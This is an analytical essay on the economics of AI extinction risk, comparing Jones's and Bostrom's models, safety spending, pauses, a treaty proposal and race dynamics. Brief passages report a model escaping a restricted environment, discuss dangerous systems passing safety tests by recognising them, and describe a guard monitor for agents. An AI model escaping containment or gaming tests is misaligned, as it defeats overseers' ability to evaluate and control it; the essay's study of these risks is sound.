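His simple model includes no growth except what the AI provides. If consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, the AI adds only eight percentage points, and extinction would end a future in which people were already getting richer. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 4%, the best running time then falls from 40 years to 15. With a discount rate of 1%, people should never switch the AI on. The model's best-known result, that a one-in-three risk of extinction is worth taking, therefore doesn't hold if consumption would grow without AI. The second model avoids this problem because it compares AI with 2% growth.

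In both models, a single planner who wants what is best for everyone makes the decision. In reality, the heads of a few companies and governments might decide, under pressure from their competitors. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones says that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If a founder's γ is 1 and the public's is 2, a 20% risk could be acceptable to the founder for growth alone but four times the most that everyone else would accept. Rich and poor people would also have different cutoffs.

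The planner also treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. A 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, because the survivors of a 10% loss could rebuild, as they could after Parfit's smaller war.

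*The Economics of p(doom)* mentions a related argument from evolutionary theory. A family line can survive one member's death if other members have children, but a danger that kills everyone at once ends every line. Evolution should therefore have favoured people who fear shared dangers more than equally probable individual ones. This explains why people might have this fear, but it doesn't show that they ought to act on it. Anyone who does can adjust Jones's cutoffs, which equal the gain from AI divided by the loss from extinction. If extinction is twice as bad as Jones assumes, every cutoff halves, so 29% would become 14.5% and 4.9% would become about 2.4%.

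### What a pause changes

Jones leaves out safety research, although he notes that it may be best to delay AI until research can't lower the risk any further. His cutoffs would then apply to the remaining risk.

One extension of his simple model lets people pause before they switch the AI on, and assumes that the yearly risk falls the longer they wait. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either extra consumption lost value slowly or the future counted heavily. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the computer code, which had stopped at a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The corrected results show that pausing is worthwhile in some cases where the original results showed it was not.

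In Jones's second model, with γ at 2, delaying AI for ten years lowers welfare as much as adding 1.6 percentage points of extinction risk would, if AI brings only faster growth. If AI would also halve mortality, the equivalent is 5.8 percentage points, because people whom AI would have saved die during the delay.

Suppose that adopting AI today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that ten years of safety research would cut this to 2%. If AI brings only growth, people should refuse it today but accept it in ten years. If it also halves mortality, the 10% risk is below the 29% cutoff, but waiting still gives higher expected welfare, about 424 compared with 412 for adopting now. A risk below the cutoff means only that adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, and people may do better still by reducing the risk first. If ten years of research cut the risk only from 10% to 8%, they should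 not wait.

### Why a similar model gives much lower cutoffs

*The Economics of p(doom)* takes a similar approach but reaches a much more cautious conclusion. With a discount rate of 3%, growth of 30% a year under AI and γ at 1.5, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. (The text of the April 2026 version gives 0.0028%, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028, so the percentage in the text is probably a slip.) The limit falls to about 0.001% with γ at 2 and rises to 45% with logarithmic utility.

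The limits for higher curvatures are so low mainly because *The Economics of p(doom)* sets well-being at zero when people have only just enough to survive. The published limits imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, so people are already extremely close to the ceiling on well-being and have almost nothing to gain from growth. Jones instead chooses his formula so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Americans' choices suggest.

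With γ at 1.5, this values a year of life at more than 400 years of consumption, far more than anyone's behavior implies. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and nothing else changes, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The very low limits are therefore poor evidence that people should refuse almost any risk. They also leave out any lives that AI might save.

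The paper is more useful on dangers that arrive late. Jones assumes that people either die at the start or are safe from AI forever. But an AI that shared people's aims at first might change, or its side effects might build up for decades. In one calculation, everyone is certain to die at a known future date, and in exchange the economy grows by 30% a year until then. With logarithmic utility and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept this bargain if extinction came at least 42 years after the AI took over. With γ at 1.5, the wait would have to be at least 196 years.

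Most people would be appalled by a plan to end humanity in 42 years, however rich it made them. The planner accepts it because, at a discount rate of 3%, a benefit 42 years away counts for 28% as much as one today. Anyone who rejects such discounting, as utilitarians usually do, should reject the planner's answer.

The planner is more cautious in another set of calculations, where the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption and has no upper limit. The planner rejects AI in practically every case with γ at 1.5 or more, because faster growth adds little well-being and brings extinction sooner.

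### Paying to reduce the risk

People might also spend money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build AI anyway and asks how much society should pay to reduce the danger. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit deaths from a disease with a mortality of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large.

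American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. On that basis, eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the risk falls within the next twenty years, people could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year to eliminate it. This calculation counts only people already alive, so even someone with a person-affecting view could accept this reasoning.

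Spending is unlikely to remove the whole risk, so Jones also models spending that removes only part of it. In the main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. In the March 2025 version, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Jones also runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best spending averages 8.1% of output and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third of them, it is zero because the risk is very small or spending does too little to reduce it.

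These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If so, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and in the main case people should spend nothing.

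A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on the formula. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year to reduce the risk, about a third of 1% of American output. Over ten years that would cost roughly $3,000 per American. With a life valued at $10 million, the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk.

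## Whether people alive today gain or lose by delay

Jones's planner also counts people who will be born later, but a patient waiting for a cure would see the choice differently. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence if only the interests of those now alive count. The question surprised some of his readers, because his earlier work, including "Astronomical Waste", had helped persuade many people that future generations matter enormously. He has not renounced that work. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but set it aside for a later paper that he says he may never write.

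Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a heart patient considering risky bypass surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill them within months. It can make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but only for a short time. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die, mostly of disease and old age.

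Bostrom's comparison to a patient describes the trade-off well but exaggerates the urgency, because his patient has months to live while the average person has decades. His confidence also varies between two versions of the paper. In the version on his website, he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the one he posted for online discussion, he calls this "plausible".

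### Where the 97% comes from

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without it. He supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

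If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom's 97% cutoff is much higher than any Jones finds with γ at 2 and ordinary discounting, mainly because Bostrom assumes a much larger medical gain. If superintelligence only halved the death rate, as Jones supposes, Bostrom's formula would give 50%. Jones gets about 26% when he counts only the benefit of longer lives, because he also gives later years less weight.

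On these assumptions, launching at any risk below 97% would raise life expectancy, but Bostrom told a critic online that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. At a risk of 96%, for example, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56 (0.04 × 1,400), but there would still be a 96% chance that everyone died at once. Few people would consider that an improvement in their prospects. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be much lower.

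The figure is a probability of extinction. Bostrom thinks people could tolerate a higher probability of misalignment, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

If safety research lowers the risk, people can gain by waiting, but some of them will die before the launch. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability p, and research reduces this risk by a constant proportion k each year. The yearly risk of dying is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, so each survivor can expect to live another 1/m₁ years.

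Waiting one more year lowers the risk by kp, which is worth kp/m₁ years of life to each person, and they also live through the year itself. But each person has a probability m₀ of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have been worth (1 − p)/m₁ years. The gain and the loss are equal when

kp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Solving for p gives the risk at which people should launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

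With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. (Bostrom lets the risk fall continuously, which makes k about 0.105.) At a risk of 50%, waiting another year adds about 75 years to each person's life expectancy and subtracts about 18, so they should wait. At a risk of 5%, it adds about 8 years and subtracts about 33, so they should launch at once. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to 19%, which matches the waiting time in Bostrom's own results.

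| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
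| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These figures are Bostrom's, except the one for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. He gives 14.3 years for that case, but his formula gives about 31, so his number is probably a misprint.

The recommended wait is short both when safety research works quickly, because the danger soon passes, and when it works very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The advice to launch at once despite a 95% risk applies only if people can't make AI any safer by waiting and would otherwise never launch it. The rows further down the table cover cases where safety research works.

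The long lifespan matters much less here than in the choice between now and never. If people could live for a million years instead of 1,400, they should launch at a risk of 19.2% instead of 18.6%. Someone who dies waiting and someone killed by the launch both miss the same long life, so lengthening it raises both losses equally. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, people who began with a 50% risk should wait almost 20 years, until the risk was about 6%.

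### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then considers people who care less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about a year in the distant future as about next year. Discounting has less effect on timing. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

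Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, and the discount rate is still 3%, the best wait falls to 6.7 years, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1 years. Even if life became infinitely good, people should still wait about three and a half years, because they can enjoy it only if they survive the launch.

A 3% discount rate lengthens the optimal wait if life after a successful AI launch would be longer but no better, because impatient people care less about the distant years it would add. If that life would be twice as good, the same rate shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because impatient people want the better life soon.

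People may also value their first extra decades more than later ones. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, which he takes from studies of how people value extra years of life. With that curvature, a 1,400-year life is about 14 times as good as a 40-year life, instead of 35. In the case where quality of life doubles, this lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, at which point the risk is still about 21%.

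Bostrom's curvature applies to years of life, whereas Jones's γ, which is often 2, applies to consumption, so this figure does not mean that the people in Bostrom's model are far more willing to take risks than those in Jones's. If Bostrom's curvature were 1 or more, immediate death would be infinitely bad, and people would refuse even the tiny risk of crossing a road.

Even so, 0.26 may be too low for a choice like this. Without discounting, it implies that someone with 40 years left should accept the coin flip if heads gave them 102 years or more. Many people would surely refuse. The number comes from studies of how people value ordinary lengths of life, and nobody knows how they would value centuries.

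### Hurrying first and pausing later

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at the same rate every year. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow again after they had solved the easier problems.

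In one of his eight scenarios, AGI arrives in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% from then on. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, people should pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and launch 6.3 years from now, when the risk would be about 20%.

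Bostrom also argues that if people could speed up the arrival of AGI, they should build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years before launching it. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come five years sooner, but at a risk of about 26%, because they would have skipped five years of slower safety research.

The length of the pause depends almost entirely on his assumptions about safety research. Many of the pauses in his results last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the times at which he assumes that progress slows down. No one has measured how fast safety research would progress during these periods. A doomer could reply that researchers may not find the worst problems in a system until it is powerful enough for those problems to do harm, in which case the best time for research might come too late.

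Bostrom adds safety tests in another version. People don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time research has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a risk r of killing everyone fails each test with probability r. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk. Passing one test raises the probability that the risk is 5% from 50% to 83%, since a system with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time and one with an 80% risk passes only 20% of the time. But if the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, a pass raises the probability of the lower risk only to 53%. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but do little to distinguish a fairly safe one from one with a 20% risk.

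With tests, people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails, rather than choosing a date in advance. In the scenario above, if they begin with no idea how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. As Bostrom points out, tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

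The model also assumes that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to how dangerous it is. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny this, because they expect that a system will behave well, whatever its goals, while it is too weak to win a conflict. If dangerous systems can recognise a test and pass it, a series of passes would make people more confident without making them safer.

### What 170,000 deaths a day are worth

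About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom cites this number to show that delaying superintelligence also loses lives. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths among people now alive. At 170,000 deaths a day, the same number die in 488 days, or about 16 months. By this measure, delaying superintelligence by 16 months to cut the risk by one percentage point would neither save nor lose lives on balance.

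A ten-year delay would lead to about 620 million deaths. It would just be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, which would save about 660 million expected lives, but not if it cut the risk only to 5%, which would save about 415 million.

This figure is based on the assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. If it prevented only half of them, one percentage point of risk would be worth 32 months of delay. New treatments would also need trials, factories and doctors, and people would keep dying while these were put in place, whether or not the launch had come sooner.

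Bostrom calculates his waiting times by giving everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 remaining years. The actual death toll of 170,000 a day is about 62 million a year, or only 0.75% of the world's population, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and most of their deaths are decades away. His models therefore exaggerate how many people would die during a short delay by a factor of about three.

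Putting 0.75% into the formula lowers the risk at which people should launch from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from nine years to about 20, or slightly less because today's population will die faster as it ages. In the version with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, the wait rises from 6.7 years to about 11. So on Bostrom's own principles, people now alive have a stronger interest in waiting than his tables indicate, at least if safety research makes steady progress.

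Death rates could also change before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom thinks that AI systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise them, by helping people make weapons, than to lower them quickly. That would be a reason to keep the pause short. But if an anti-ageing treatment arrived first, people could reasonably wait much longer. For example, he suggests that if a treatment cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to see it.

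Some readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although it could change his answer completely. He replied that progress on ageing has been slow, and that AI might speed it up before anyone builds a superintelligence. He sees this as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. It is also a reason to develop narrow medical AI first, because fewer people would then die while waiting for superintelligence.

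### What changes when future people count

Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 16 months if only present deaths count, but "Astronomical Waste" put the figure at over 10 million years on the impersonal view.

Delay has another drawback on the impersonal view, because something else might cause extinction in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as the background risk would lower the chance of surviving until the launch.

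The formula for the best time to launch is almost the same as Bostrom's, but with the yearly risk of extinction in place of each person's risk of dying. If superintelligence removes all later dangers, m₁ is zero. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and research lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year. The best time to launch is then when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%, which takes about 38 years if that risk starts at 50%. With the superforecasters' background risk of 0.013% a year, the wait is about 57 years.

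Slower research makes larger risks acceptable. If the risk from AI fell by only 2% a year, humanity should launch at about 5%, given the same 0.1% background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people should accept more risk, because each year they are far more likely to die than to see humanity go extinct. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. A selfish developer who would refuse to launch at a 30% risk might go ahead once new techniques had cut it to 15%, even though waiting longer would have reduced it further.

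Most people probably care about future generations to some extent, though less than about themselves and their families. One reader recalculated Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. So even a modest concern for future generations greatly changes the model's advice.

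### Objections to counting only existing people

According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), the prominent accelerationist known as Beff Jezos praised Bostrom's paper, while the philosopher Émile Torres found it abhorrent. The paper gives accelerationists only partial support, because Bostrom recommends a pause before deployment and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

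That disclaimer did not satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because if anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. He fears policymakers will take the paper literally.

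Bostrom has said online that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, or one of several parties in a "moral parliament", in which someone unsure about ethics gives each theory some of the votes. He also points out that he has written several papers from the impersonal view alone, and that philosophers normally work out what a theory implies. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but it gives people little reason to follow the paper's advice unless they also know what the other theories imply.

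One commenter called it "deeply sociopathic" to ignore everyone who might live later. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance at immortality, and people might well have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that voters and governments care far more about their present citizens than about people who may live thousands of years from now. This is true, but they can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

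Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and ignores most of their other wishes. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He thinks a decision this large should require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and considers it elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent.

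When a reader raised a similar point about the surgery comparison, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from someone else's analysis of the options. That is fair, but surgeons operate only on patients who agree, while a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including those who refused.

Many people want their children to live happy lives, and many want the world to go on after them. Bostrom accepts that concern for children and grandchildren is a reason to wait longer, but he thinks concern for ageing parents, who may not survive a delay, roughly cancels it out. He says the wish for the world to go on belongs in the impersonal analysis he set aside. But existing people have this wish, so an analysis of what is good for them should arguably include it.

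Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, as for Jones's planner, a 97% chance of extinction is therefore no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the certain killing monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble is even worse.

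Bostrom answered that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. He added that people who care about equality may object to a deal that kills some and gives others enormously long lives, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. These are reasons to think that a deal certain to kill some people is worse in some ways than a gamble on extinction. They don't explain why the gamble should be acceptable at the same odds, and Bostrom does not claim that it is.

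Several readers also objected that some outcomes could be worse than death. If a few people used superintelligence to rule forever, everyone else might live for centuries in servitude. Bostrom's models leave out such outcomes, so they overstate the value of a launch for anyone who thinks lasting tyranny is a realistic danger.

### Whether anyone would pause at the end

Bostrom's advice depends on developers stopping when they have the most to gain from continuing. One reader compared this to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

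Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, drive the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He finds one kind relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses its lead over its rivals to make its system safer. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a small number of months, much less than 1.3 years. A longer pause would need help from governments or an agreement between rivals.

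His scenario with a 50% risk today and AGI in five years shows how much the outcome depends on the pause. The table gives the risk of extinction at launch, calculated from his assumed rates of progress.

| Pause before deployment | AGI in five years | AGI at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 years | 20% | 26% |
| 3.6 months | 27% | 35% |
| None | 39% | 50% |

On Bostrom's assumptions, hurrying is slightly better for people alive today if there is a pause of 1.3 years, because they reach the benefits five years sooner, but clearly worse if there is no pause. The possible loss is more than three times the possible gain, so hurrying is the better choice only if they are at least 78% sure that the full pause will happen. If the pause could last only 3.6 months, about as long as a leading developer might manage alone, not hurrying would be better for them.

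## Whether there are choices between racing ahead and stopping

Hardly anyone who wants to restrain AI proposes to stop technology in general. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban superintelligence but keep much other AI, and Amodei wants to approach it more slowly. Others would first build less dangerous kinds of AI, or better defences. If one of these plans can work, people can avoid both a reckless gamble and lasting stagnation. Critics doubt that any would last, because each could turn into a race or a permanent ban.

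### A treaty against superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares put *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on their book's website as an illustration, and they call its numbers guesses. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the treaty would restrict the training that might produce such a system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis et al. (2025), works out a similar plan.

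Both plans measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. According to MIRI's summary of its plan, inspectors would monitor any training run above 10²² operations, and nobody could conduct one above 10²⁴. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵. Developers could therefore train a new model with less than a tenth of the operations used for GPT-4, though people would keep access to current AI applications that are safe.

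Inspectors would enforce this by tracking chips, which are easier to find than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and only ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But MIRI sets a stricter limit of 10²³ for further training an existing model, which the same chips could reach in about ten weeks, so that rule would be much easier to break in secret.

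MIRI's plan permits narrow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Google DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold that won the 2020 protein-structure prediction contest in about eleven days, on hardware equal to about eight H100s. This took fewer than 10²² operations, so the developers would not have needed permission under the plan. But the mathematical proofs of 2026 came from general models, and the plan's treaty would rule out more powerful successors, so it would hold back mathematics more than protein science.

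The treaty has no end date. Its members would review it every three years, and any of them could leave with 12 months' notice. The Romanian article *Peste 850 de oameni de știință cer interzicerea dezvoltării superinteligenţei artificiale* reports that the signatories of an October 2025 public statement, including Hinton and Bengio, wanted superintelligence prohibited until there was both significant public support and scientific consensus that developers could build and control it safely.

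The limits would also become less effective as researchers learned to train models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, after a little over two years a permitted training run could achieve what had once taken ten times as much. MIRI would therefore restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods too. That restriction would go well beyond banning superintelligence, since more efficient training would also help people who build medical AI. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

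As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think their plan would work if governments adopted it now, but they concede that technical advances could weaken it and that governments don't yet have the political will.

### Slowing down for a limited time

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, and wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for mechanisms to be ready in case people need them.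 It would not slow research yet, so even someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today could sign it. But preparing these tools could take years, and the signatories fear that AI research may accelerate before then.

In September, Amodei went further and said he wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models and spend the time on better security, alignment, testing and methods for seeing what happens inside a model. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. A developer whose model reached a certain level of capability would need evidence that the model was safe before continuing. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, described four versions of this idea, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a law that requires developers to test their models and stop if they find dangerous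 capabilities.

In his November sequel, Amodei asked for such a law, but only for the companies with the most advanced models. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. The agency could also block training above certain levels of capability, but Amodei didn't say what those levels should be, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

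Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to driving at 50 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the sequel, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes AI might need six more generations once it begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would take 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days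 would take 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models during each wait.

Still, counting only deaths among people alive today, the longer wait would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk of extinction by just over one percentage point. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei is committed to the view that competent management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody understands how to align a superintelligence, 18 months of better management might reduce the risk very little.

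### AI that is narrow, or that does not act

People could also build only systems that lack the abilities doomers fear most. Narrow AI could keep designing drugs, reading scans and finding patients for trials. For a drug like rentosertib, most of the remaining development time is spent on trials that a superintelligence might not speed up much, so narrow AI may provide much of the benefit that a superintelligence would.

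Narrow AI would help less with diseases whose cause is unknown. Finding the cause may require a system that can read the whole literature, form a theory and plan experiments, and that system would no longer be very narrow. Restricting AI to narrow uses is also a better protection against losing control than against misuse, since a program that predicts how proteins behave could help someone design a toxin.

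Yoshua Bengio proposes an AI system with broad knowledge but no goals of its own, which he and his colleagues called "Scientist AI" in a February 2025 paper. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Asked whether a drug would damage the liver, for instance, it might give a probability of 12%. It would not try to please anyone or bring about any outcome. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

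He also wants to use such a system to guard other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The guard would need a model of the world at least as good as the agent's, or it might fail to recognise a harmful plan that the agent had found.

The main weakness of Bengio's proposal is that people could easily turn a good predictor into an agent. They could ask it which action would be most likely to make them rich, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could repeat these steps without a person. Companies would have a strong incentive to write one, because customers pay for systems that complete tasks. Bengio's design might remove the danger that an AI system acquires goals by accident, but stopping people from adding goals deliberately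 would still require rules.

### Building defences first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed what he called differential technological development. He thought people would probably develop most possible technologies eventually if research continued, but that they should try to change the order by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, people would be safer if they could make vaccines quickly before it became easy to design new viruses.

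Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal in November 2023, soon after Andreessen published his manifesto. He called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology and their distrust of central control, but he wants to accelerate work on defences such as secure software, clean indoor air and early detection of epidemics. This plan needs no ban or treaty, and it would do some good even if the doomers were wrong about AI.

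But the same ability can often be used for both attack and defence. After one of its models escaped a restricted environment in September 2026, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's computers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), programmers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing that it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. Finding one such flaw is enough for an attacker, but defenders must also repair it and get everyone to install the repair.

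Better defences would make it harder for terrorists, or a moderately capable AI, to do great damage. Doomers doubt that such defences would stop a superintelligence, which could look for weaknesses that nobody had thought to defend. Even Buterin, who strongly prefers decentralisation, doesn't rely on defences alone. In January 2025 he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if weaker measures failed. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week.

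### Why rivals might carry on

All these plans except the last require holding something back, and a competitor who does not join in can gain from that. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI's leaders that progress might have to slow down but that no laboratory could risk doing it alone. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who marched for a treaty in November, likewise said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States does, China takes it, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*.

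Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the players think the race is. Suppose a country values surviving ahead of its rival at 100, level with it at 80 and behind it at 40, and values extinction at 0. If both countries hold back, a 2% risk of extinction remains. The table shows what each outcome is worth if racing by either country raises that risk to 10% or to 30%. The numbers are invented to show how the incentives change.

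| Outcome | Racing brings a 10% risk | Racing brings a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 78 each | 78 each |
| One races | 90 for the racer, 36 for the other | 70 for the racer, 28 for the other |
| Both race | 72 each | 56 each |

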